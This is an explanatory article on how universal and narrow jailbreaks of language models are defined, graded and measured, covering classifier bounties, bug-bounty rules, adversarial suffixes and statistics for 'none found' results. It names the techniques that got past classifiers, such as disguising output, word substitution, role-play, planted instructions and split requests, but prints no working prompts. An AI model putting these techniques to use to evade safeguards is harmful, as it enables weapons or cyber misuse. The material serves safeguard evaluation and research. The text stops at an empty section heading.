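# Universal and non-universal jailbreaks: how the distinction is defined and what it says about the severity of a safeguard failure

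## What a jailbreak is and what makes one universal

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting an AI system that makes it do something its safeguards should have blocked. Most jailbreaks target large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models and add other safeguards so that they will not help a user build a weapon or break into a computer network. A jailbreak is universal if it unlocks most of what the safeguards block in a whole domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and non-universal, or narrow, if it unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours.

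Developers and government testers use the distinction between universal and non-universal jailbreaks when they judge how serious a safeguard failure is. Companies include it in the rules of their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It was also central to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. Yet the word "universal" has no settled meaning. It came from older research on image classifiers, and the organisations that now apply it to jailbreaks attach different conditions to it, so they can disagree about whether the same jailbreak is universal.

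### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are everything that limits misuse of a deployed model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, restricts the term to technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Anthropic uses the term more broadly. Its July 2026 account of Fable 5 listed access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring, each of which acts at a different time.

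Access rules apply before anyone types a request. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic released one underlying model under two names in June 2026. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity.

A user's request may go through a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system whose only job is to judge whether text is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of them placed around one of Anthropic's models. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate crosses a threshold. The model between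 them is also trained to refuse dangerous requests. The classifiers also compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, a user might ask for the answer in a private code that the output classifier could not interpret, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to catch such requests.

Finally, Anthropic monitors for misuse by analysing past conversations for patterns. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can research and respond to jailbreaks, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* of 12 June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes related measures at other companies, including bounties meant to catch attacks spreading on the internet and efforts to find and ban malicious users.

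Sharma and colleagues compare layered safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research in which each slice has holes but the holes rarely line up. Anthropic calls the same idea defence in depth. With several layers, "the safeguards failed" can describe quite different events. One prompt may get past the model's trained refusal, but the output classifier then cuts the answer off after a few words. Another may get a full answer past both classifiers, but the monitoring team then notices the conversation and closes the account. The attacker has beaten one layer in the first case and nearly all of them in the second, and someone who saw only a screenshot of the model beginning to comply could not tell how far the attack had gone.

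In June 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it had no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. VPNCentral is right that getting a model past a conversational refusal is different from defeating an external classifier, but in this case the claim about the classifiers came from Anthropic, which built them.

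The layers do not all cover the same subjects either. Refusal training covers many, while developers often build extra classifiers for only one or two. The UK AI Security Institute found that a monitoring model built against one category of request can leave other categories much easier to jailbreak, and that even within a category, some malicious requests get a direct answer without a jailbreak. A prompt that makes a model write an insult may therefore have faced only one layer, while the same prompt attached to a question about pathogens would have faced four.

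Models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, are the extreme case. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the surrounding classifiers and remove the trained refusals with little effort, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine. The breadth of a particular jailbreak matters little for such a model, because an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

### Three meanings of "universal"

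People have called an attack universal because it works on any request, on many models, or for anyone who copies it. These properties are independent. For example, a method might get one model to answer nearly every request it would normally refuse, but fail on all other models and require a specialist's skill at every step. A sentence that thousands of people have copied from a forum might work on ten models but produce nothing more harmful than swearing.

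An attack that also works on other models is usually called "transferable", and keeping that term separate from "universal" avoids confusion. Breadth is the share of distinct blocked tasks that one jailbreak method unlocks. When developers and testers now call a jailbreak universal, they are nearly always referring to its breadth on a given model.

There is no single term for how easily a jailbreak can be copied. Anthropic's July 2026 draft severity scale treats breadth as another word for universality, and separately scores how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack and how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Keeping these apart from breadth is useful in practice because a prompt that works for anyone who copies it is likely to stop working soonest, while the mechanism behind it may last much longer. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of several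 companies' models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to do poorly, since providers patch exact attacks that circulate widely. They therefore built new prompts using the mechanisms behind public ones.

### From image noise to jailbreak suffixes

The technical use of "universal" began in research on image classifiers. Researchers already knew how to compute faint noise that, when added to a particular photograph, made a classifier mislabel it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found a single noise pattern, barely visible to humans, that did this to most natural images.

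Their definition called a perturbation universal if it changed the classifier's label on at least a chosen share of images while its size stayed under a chosen limit, so *universal* never meant "on every image". A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), reports that these perturbations fooled leading classifiers on about 80 per cent of images or more, with their size held to 4 per cent of the image's magnitude. A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), suggests that including both parameters in the name would be more exact. Nobody adopted this suggestion, and the missing threshold has caused problems ever since.

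The same patterns also fooled networks other than the one they were computed for. The 2018 survey reports the inventors' claim that the patterns were "doubly universal", across images and to some extent across networks, so the founding work already used the word in both senses. The 2021 survey specifies that the name referred to images, not models.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text. They found triggers, short sequences of tokens that pushed a language model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger cut accuracy from 89.94 per cent to 0.55 per cent. On a reading-comprehension test, another made a model answer 72 per cent of "why" questions with the same violent phrase. They needed full access to one model's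 internals to find a trigger, but the triggers also worked on other models in every task they tried.

By 2023 the targets were chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. The title of Zou and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) names universality and transferability as separate properties. They used openly available models to compute strings of tokens that made the models comply when appended to a harmful request, and the strings also worked against commercial systems including ChatGPT and Claude. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), however, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that a string tuned on one open model scored around 24 per cent against GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2 on a measure of how helpful the answers were to someone with harmful intent.

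Gupta and colleagues also show that a jailbreak can work across many requests on one model yet barely transfer to others. In one experiment, they tuned a prefix over a collection of harmful requests so that it would be universal on the model under attack, but they built it from that model's internal numerical codes instead of words. It had almost no effect on other models. In another experiment, they tuned a suffix made of ordinary text on two models that handle both images and language, then tried it on fourteen more. A single suffix could succeed every time on one of the fourteen and never on another, and it tended to do better on models built on the same underlying language model. Their explanation is that all these systems take in the same text and learn to treat it in similar ways, but each arranges its internal codes differently, so an attack on text can exploit similarities that an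 attack on one model's internal codes cannot.

These strings are now mostly of historical interest where classifiers are in place. Sharma and colleagues count the method of Zou and colleagues among the universal strategies that an output classifier mitigates, since the classifier checks the answer for harmful content however odd the request looked. The change in target from image classifiers to chatbots also changed what counts as success, because an image classifier is either fooled or not, while a chatbot that stops refusing may still produce something vague, wrong or useless. Any definition of a universal jailbreak has to specify how to treat such answers.

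### The definitions now in use

A jailbreak method's breadth is the fraction of blocked requests in some domain that it unlocks. To compute it, a tester has to decide what counts as one method, which requests belong to the domain, and how good an answer must be for a request to count as unlocked. The tester also needs a cut-off above which the method is universal. Definitions differ on these points, and several leave one or more of them unspecified.

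Sharma and colleagues give the fullest definition, in which a universal jailbreak is a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and yields highly detailed and specific harmful information. They derive each requirement from the attacker they have in mind, an untrained person who wants to carry out a long technical process. The method has to be reliable because this person cannot check the answers, it has to work on nearly all of the questions because the process has many steps, and its answers have to be detailed because general knowledge would not be enough. A jailbreak that meets all of these requirements in effect turns the model into one without safeguards.

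Sharma and colleagues also ran a bounty, and its rules made the definition concrete. They set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000, with the payment depending on how many questions a participant got answered. They compared the answers with those of a model without restrictions, using a lenient standard that required half as much detail and a strict one that required a similar amount. No participant got all ten questions answered to either standard, but a method might easily have met the lenient standard and failed the strict one, so the definition needs to put a number on "detailed" as well as on "most".

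The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested these classifiers with Anthropic, starts from the same idea. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks there, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a universal jailbreak resembles a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, as opposed to a single occasion on which the model said something toxic. AISI's written definition is looser. In its trends report, it calls an attack universal if it works "across a range of malicious requests" on a given model, without specifying how wide the range must be or how good the answers must be. AISI does say that the universal jailbreaks it has found draw out information nearly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. One of its comparisons measures success by the model's rate of compliance, and there AISI warns that compliance alone does not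 show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Anthropic's wording loosened in 2026. In its statement of 12 June, it described a universal jailbreak as a method that gets past the safeguards very broadly and unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", and non-universal jailbreaks as ones that bring out some cyber information in specific circumstances. On 30 June it spoke of a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Compared with the 2025 paper, "the vast majority" has become "a wide range", and the condition on detail is gone. What has to stay the same also narrowed from an approach to a prompt, then became a technique in July. These were public announcements, and Anthropic may have intended no change, but the looser wording matters because Anthropic also used them to argue that the June jailbreak was narrow.

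OpenAI has defined the term "universal jailbreak" mainly through prizes. *Agent bio bug bounty*, published in July 2025, asked for one prompt that would get all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry safety questions answered from a clean chat. It offered $25,000 to the first person to do this and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several different prompts. OpenAI used the phrase "true universal jailbreak" only for the single prompt.

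The later rules moved further in the same direction. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes but required the prompt to succeed "without prompting moderation", so it also had to go unnoticed by another safeguard. By April 2026, the prize for using several prompts was gone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions instead of ten and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear them all. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

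An all-or-nothing rule is stricter than it may look. If a prompt succeeds on each question with probability *p*, and the questions are independent and equally hard, it succeeds on all *n* questions in one pass with probability *p* to the power *n*. A prompt that works 90 per cent of the time would succeed on all ten questions about 35 per cent of the time, and on all five about 59 per cent of the time. For a prompt that works 75 per cent of the time, the figures are about 6 and 24 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to how much harder it is to answer all the questions than most of them, because real questions are neither independent nor equally hard, and a contestant can try again. They suggest that the cut from ten questions to five made it easier for a single prompt to succeed on all of them, if the questions stayed as hard as before. Removing the second prize seems to have taken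 away the incentive to look for a method that needs several prompts.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI use another rule, the first here with a numerical cut-off. They combine known attack components, fix every detail of each combination before running it, and call the result a variant. A variant counts as universal if it succeeds on more than 75 per cent of attempts in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Because one domain is enough, their count of universal jailbreaks includes some that work only on questions about explosives and others that work in three or more domains. They report this spread across domains separately.

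| Definition | What must stay fixed | Over which requests | How good the answers must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | A prompting approach, possibly automated | The vast majority in one domain | Highly detailed and specific |
| Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | A method | A wide range of cyber capabilities | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 30 June 2026 | A prompt | An entire class of harmful behaviours | Not stated |
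| UK AI Security Institute | An attack on a given model | A range of malicious requests | Not in the definition; near an unguarded model's accuracy in the cases found |
| OpenAI, bounties of 2025 and 2026 | One prompt, from a clean chat | All ten set questions, later all five | A successful answer; no public grading scale |
| Timm and colleagues | One exact variant | More than 75 per cent in at least one of five domains | Operational compliance |

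### Minor, narrow harmful and universal

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed three grades of jailbreak, which separate many unlike cases that a two-way split into universal and narrow would group together as narrow. The grades depend on the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. A minor jailbreak gets a request from this band through, or sometimes an ambiguous one, without reaching the core of harmful behaviour that the safeguards exist to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches that core at one specific point. Anthropic rates these as typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. A universal jailbreak gives access to an entire class of harmful behaviours, and Anthropic regards it as the most concerning kind.

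A narrow harmful jailbreak differs from a minor one in how dangerous the unlocked behaviour is, while a universal jailbreak differs from a narrow harmful one in breadth. Because the grades combine these two scales, some cases are hard to grade. A jailbreak that unlocked the whole safety margin and nothing beyond it would presumably be minor, even though it would be very broad. One that unlocked six harmful behaviours out of fifty would be more than narrow but far from universal, and Anthropic doesn't say at what number the grade changes.

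The boundary of the lowest grade can also move while the model stays the same. In its July account, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual use means that both attackers and defenders want the capability. Low-risk dual use overlaps considerably with the safety margin. Finding software flaws is low-risk if other tools can already find them, and high-risk if other widely available models would miss them. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find a certain flaw could therefore be narrow harmful one month and minor a few months later, after a rival's model had learned to find the same flaw. Anthropic was grading its own product on a scale it had just drawn up when it placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in the minor grade.

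### One method, several verdicts

Whether a jailbreak counts as universal can depend on the definition, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a tester writes a program that rewords any blocked request, submits it, and tries another wording whenever the model refuses. The tester runs it on 100 blocked questions about biological weapons and gets 90 of them answered, in as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. Each successful wording works for only one question. The program fails completely on questions about cyberattacks.

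This is a universal jailbreak under Sharma and colleagues' definition, which allows for automation. Nine questions in ten is a fair reading of "the vast majority", and the answers have the required detail. It also meets AISI's definition, because one attack works across a range of malicious requests on a given model.

OpenAI would not give the program its main prize, because no single prompt clears the questions. Under the July 2025 rules, the tester could have claimed the $10,000 for several prompts if the program got through all ten questions. Under the April 2026 rules, it could have earned at most a discretionary award. Timm and colleagues would score each wording as a separate variant. Each succeeds on one question in 100, far short of 75, and their tests excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies. The program is not universal under Anthropic's 12 June definition either, because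 it unlocks no cyber capability. Under the 30 June definition, the answer depends on whether "a prompt" is meant literally. The tester has 90 narrow harmful jailbreaks if it is, and one universal jailbreak if it is shorthand for a method.

An attacker with this program gets the same 90 answers however the prompts are counted, so a definition that holds the strategy fixed reflects the danger more closely than one that holds the prompt fixed. The single-prompt rule still has practical merits. A company can check a claim by pasting one text into ten clean chats, and it can compare two contestants without arguing over what belongs to a "strategy". A prompt that works everywhere is also easier than a strategy to pass on to people with no skill, though how easily a jailbreak can be shared is a different property from how much it unlocks.

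## How tests measure the breadth of a jailbreak

To find out how broad a jailbreak is, a tester needs a set of questions that the safeguards should block. The tester applies one fixed method to every question and counts the useful answers. The most careful tests judge usefulness against what the model, or a similar one, writes when it has no safeguards:

> breadth = (questions on which the method draws an answer at least *q* times as good as the unguarded model's) ÷ (all questions in the test)

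The quality bar *q* is a fraction between 0 and 1. If *q* is 0.5 and the unguarded model's answer earns ten points, a jailbroken answer needs at least five to pass. A method that passes on eight questions out of ten has a breadth of 80 per cent. This result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the calculation.

### The choices behind the number

The same jailbreak can look much broader in a test made up of easy questions than in one made up of hard questions. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran on their prototype classifiers, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest of the ten questions, but only four contained one to the hardest. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend choosing questions that someone planning an attack would need answered. Testers also write different questions from one another, so 80 per cent in one test may not mean the same as 80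 per cent in another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, as well as how well a model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards.

A short list of questions gives only a rough estimate of a jailbreak's breadth. If a jailbreak works on eight of ten questions drawn at random from a domain, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its breadth over the whole domain runs from about 44 to 97 per cent.

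Sharma and colleagues used language models to grade jailbroken answers. For each question, they collected answers from a model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, and used a language model to turn the key facts into a checklist. A grading model then gave each jailbroken answer points for the checklist items it contained, and they compared the total with the helpful model's average. This method works even if the answer is in another language, but it rewards quantity. Many of the highest-scoring reports came from exploiting the checklist instead of defeating the classifiers. Some testers got the model to write at such length that it mentioned many items in passing, and others reworded the question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was the weakest part of their system, and that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than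 their scores suggested.

Other graders are cruder. Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, scored answers from older open models in two ways. One counted an answer as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase, and the other used a classifier to judge whether the answer was unsafe. For one automated attack on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the success rate on new questions within ten tries was 46.2 per cent by the first method and 26.0 per cent by the second.

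A jailbreak's measured breadth can also depend on how detailed an answer must be to pass. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty, nine of the 113 reports passed more than six questions when an answer needed half the unguarded model's detail, but none passed more than five when it needed the same detail. The standard matters because tricks that hide an answer from a classifier often make the model worse at its task. In a 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a benchmark of difficult science questions. The model got 74.2 per cent right without them, 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. A jailbreak can therefore get a reply to every question while many of the replies are wrong. Comparing answers with the unguarded model's also cannot show whether the unguarded answers would have helped an attacker.

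Finally, the tester has to decide what share of the questions a method must pass to count as universal. The 2026 paper used two cut-offs on a set of eight questions. An attack that passed more than five was a "high-risk vulnerability", and only one that passed all eight counted as universal. A method that passed six would be a high-risk vulnerability but would just miss FAR.AI's cut-off for a universal jailbreak, which is more than 75 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, doesn't use a share of questions. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum gives its top score for scope to a jailbreak that works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

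### Questions the attack has not seen

A jailbreak tuned on a set of questions may work on those questions and few others. To estimate how well it will work on new questions, a tester has to hold some questions back while the attacker develops the jailbreak, then score it on those.

Hsu and colleagues reported success rates on both training questions and new ones, and the gap can be large. When any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the automated attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 38.8 per cent of its training questions at the first try, but on only 8.7 per cent of new ones. Within ten tries, the figures were 66.7 and 46.2 per cent. Their own method had a smaller gap on the related Llama 2 7B, succeeding within ten tries on 53.5 per cent of training questions and 48.1 per cent of new ones.

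Research on universal suffixes, the strings of tokens that an attacker appends to a request, usually treats universality as a score rather than a yes-or-no property. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) computed 1,200 suffixes for a small open model from Google, tuning each on a single harmful instruction. They combined every suffix with each of 741 instructions, producing nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1, and a grade of 0.65 or more counted as a success. A suffix's universality score was its success rate over all 741 instructions, almost all of which had played no part in its tuning.

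Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of the instructions (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent. None of these would be universal by FAR.AI's rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues call suffixes that work on more instructions "more universal", which makes sense for a score but could mislead a reader who expects a universal suffix to work on nearly all of them.

Sharma and colleagues gave participants in their bounties all the questions in advance. This made the task easier, so a failure to find a universal jailbreak is stronger evidence that the safeguards resist one. It also makes a success weaker evidence that the jailbreak is universal, because a participant can adapt a method to the wording of each question and may end up with one that works only on those questions.

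Defenders also need held-out material, in their case attacks that are new to the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test of an improved version of their classifiers on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, which used techniques and disguises absent from the classifiers' training data. The guarded model refused more than 95 per cent of these attempts, while the same model without classifiers refused 14 per cent.

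### Ten questions, ten methods

Suppose two testers each try ten methods once on each of the same ten questions. Each of the first tester's methods works on one question, and no two work on the same one. The second tester has one method that works on nine questions, another that works only on the tenth, and eight that never work.

| | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
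| Successful attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 10% |
| Questions unlocked by at least one method | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Breadth of the best method | 10% | 90% |

Both testers have the same success rate and the same pooled coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one of their methods unlocks. But the first has ten narrow jailbreaks, while the second has one that most definitions would call universal. On a similar eleventh question, the second tester's best method would probably work again, while the first tester would probably need a new one.

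Pooled coverage is still worth reporting because attackers can combine methods, which is why Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports. At the stricter quality standard, the best participant's reports together contained answers to six of the ten questions, one more than the best single report. But pooled coverage describes a collection of methods, so it can rise to 100 per cent without any single method becoming broader.

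The results of Hsu and colleagues combine the two in a less obvious way. Their ten-try score counts a question as unlocked if any of ten prompts works. Their one-try score measures the breadth of a fixed procedure for choosing prompts, rather than the breadth of any single prompt. The procedure ranks the prompts afresh for each question and starts with the most promising, so different questions may get different prompts on the first try.

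### Success rates per attempt

Most published figures on jailbreaks are rates per attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that one attempt will break a model's safeguards on chemical or biological weapons. In December 2026, the rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4 per cent for chemical misuse and 2.9 per cent for biological misuse. The rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. The attacks included single messages and longer conversations.

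These rates are useful for comparing models under the same set of attacks, but they cannot be used to distinguish the two testers in the example. If 100 methods are each tried once on 100 questions and 1.4 per cent of attempts succeed, there are 140 successes in 10,000 attempts. One method might unlock all 100 questions, with the other 40 successes scattered among the remaining methods. That would be an urgent problem for the developer. But the rate would be the same if each method unlocked only one or two questions, which would leave the developer with a long list of small problems instead.

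Gray Swan also runs public competitions, and the figures from one of them have the same ambiguity. In that competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8 per cent. Only 1,179 people succeeded, with an average of about 133 breaks each. They might have reused a few broad methods or found a new trick for each request, and the totals fit either explanation. The competition also counts every user message as an attempt, so someone who breaks a model on the twentieth message of a conversation has a success rate of 5 per cent, even if the same conversation works every time.

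Success rates over several attempts are higher than rates for a single attempt, so the two should not be compared directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* explains that Gray Swan's figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If each attempt has a 1.4 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, that chance is 19 per cent. iAfrica also reports Gray Swan's finding that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Persistence is separate from breadth, because an attacker who keeps trying until one question is answered may have to start again on the next.

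### The first Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the pair of classifiers that read requests and answers, have undergone the longest public series of tests aimed at universal jailbreaks. The first test was a two-month bounty on a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405. They counted 183 participants as active because each had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

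The researchers used usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports, to estimate the time spent at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" refers to the lower end of that interval. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

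The bounty produced no universal jailbreak. One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens of text after the output classifier flagged the response. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers.

The prototype was robust, but it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained cheaper classifiers with a broader list of permitted topics, this time for chemical weapons only. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, these raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that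 succeeded fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. However, these tests used prepared attacks, which nobody adapted to the new classifiers.

In a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, Sharma and colleagues set eight questions about chemical weapons as successive levels. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on them in more than 300,000 chat interactions. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

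Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. All four had the same best score, but Anthropic judged their jailbreaks differently. It considered one universal, and called another borderline because the participant had fed the model parts of the answer to the last question and substantially changed the method for some others. The other two entrants got detailed answers to every question but did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful strategies were disguising text so the output classifier would miss it, replacing telltale words with innocent ones, using role-play, and planting instructions in the prompt.

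The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have studied the attacks and responded. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those on the fourth question, but Anthropic found that only 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun.

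### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, now with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as first authors. Participants in further bounties on the older design had found attacks that split a harmful request into scattered pieces or disguised the answer. Some of the disguised answers made sense only alongside the question, which the old output classifier did not see. The main change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

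Running an exchange classifier on every conversation took a lot of compute, so a later version used a lighter classifier to pick out suspicious exchanges first. The final system replaced this first stage with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it writes. The probe uses almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier.

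The bounties used eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To meet the quality bar, an answer needed at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answer. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

| System | Model guarded | Queries by testers | Attacks passing more than five of eight | Attacks passing all eight | Compute cost, older design = 100 | Share of live traffic refused |
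|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Sharma and colleagues compare the systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which fell from 0.0187 for the older design to 0.005 for the final one. This measure improves on an ordinary success rate because its numerator counts only broad attacks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Those who found the four attacks that passed all eight questions on the older design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

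The rows are not strictly comparable, however. Before testing the last two systems, Sharma and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. They also changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks, paying less for attacks that answered fewer questions and adding a bonus for each answer with at least 75 per cent of the unguarded model's detail. The practice and the new rewards should have made broad attacks easier to find, or at least given participants more reason to look for them, which strengthens the results for the later systems. But the new questions could have been harder than the ones they replaced.

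The drop in cost and refusals is easier to establish, since Anthropic measured both on its own traffic. It ran the final system's classifiers in the background on live conversations from December 2025 to January 2026, and they flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. The prototype's 44 per cent refusal rate had left open whether a system could resist universal jailbreaks and still be usable, and the final system suggests that it can.

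### What "none found" proves

A test that finds no universal jailbreak cannot show that none exists, but it can put an upper limit on the chance that an attempt finds one. Suppose attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* failures, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

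FAR.AI's leaderboard comes close to meeting these conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each model, and that none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the 1,000 random attacks, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. Including the expert-guided attacks would lower it to 0.2 per cent, but that figure is harder to defend because an expert's choices are not random draws.

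Both limits apply only to attacks like those FAR.AI tried, which combined publicly documented techniques. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks (6.3 per cent), compared with 385 of 500 attacks built with expert guidance (77 per cent). A model's value of *p* therefore depends on how the attacker searches for jailbreaks.

Human red-teaming is further from the rule's assumptions. For the final system in the 2026 paper, finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries would put the upper limit at about one in 66,000 queries. But a tester may spend hundreds of queries refining one idea, and if the idea is hopeless, they all fail. If 1,000 attempts came in groups of 100 that always succeeded or failed together, they would provide only as much information as ten independent attempts. If none succeeded, the upper limit would be about 26 per cent instead of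 0.3 per cent.

Counting people instead of queries is more cautious. None of the 183 active participants in the first bounty found a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6 per cent on the share of such people who could. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants succeeded. If that was also the true rate in the first bounty, there was a 58 per cent chance that none of the 183 would be able to find one. The two tests used different questions, and people are not fully independent either, since they read the same forums and try the same published tricks. Still, the second result gives no reason to think that the first was a fluke or that the classifiers had become weaker.

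The same caution applies to the final system, which had no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries. The older design had four in 695,000. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. The final system also had only one high-risk vulnerability. The older design's rate would produce 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. Both calculations treat queries as independent, and clustering would make a low count even more likely. The final system may well be much stronger, but the bounty alone is too small to establish that.

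A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Bounty testers sent the two-stage version 569,000 queries without finding one, which by the rule of three would put the upper limit at about one in 190,000 queries. Expert red-teamers outside the programme nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and what Sharma and colleagues call "substantial effort".

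## How hard it has been to find universal jailbreaks

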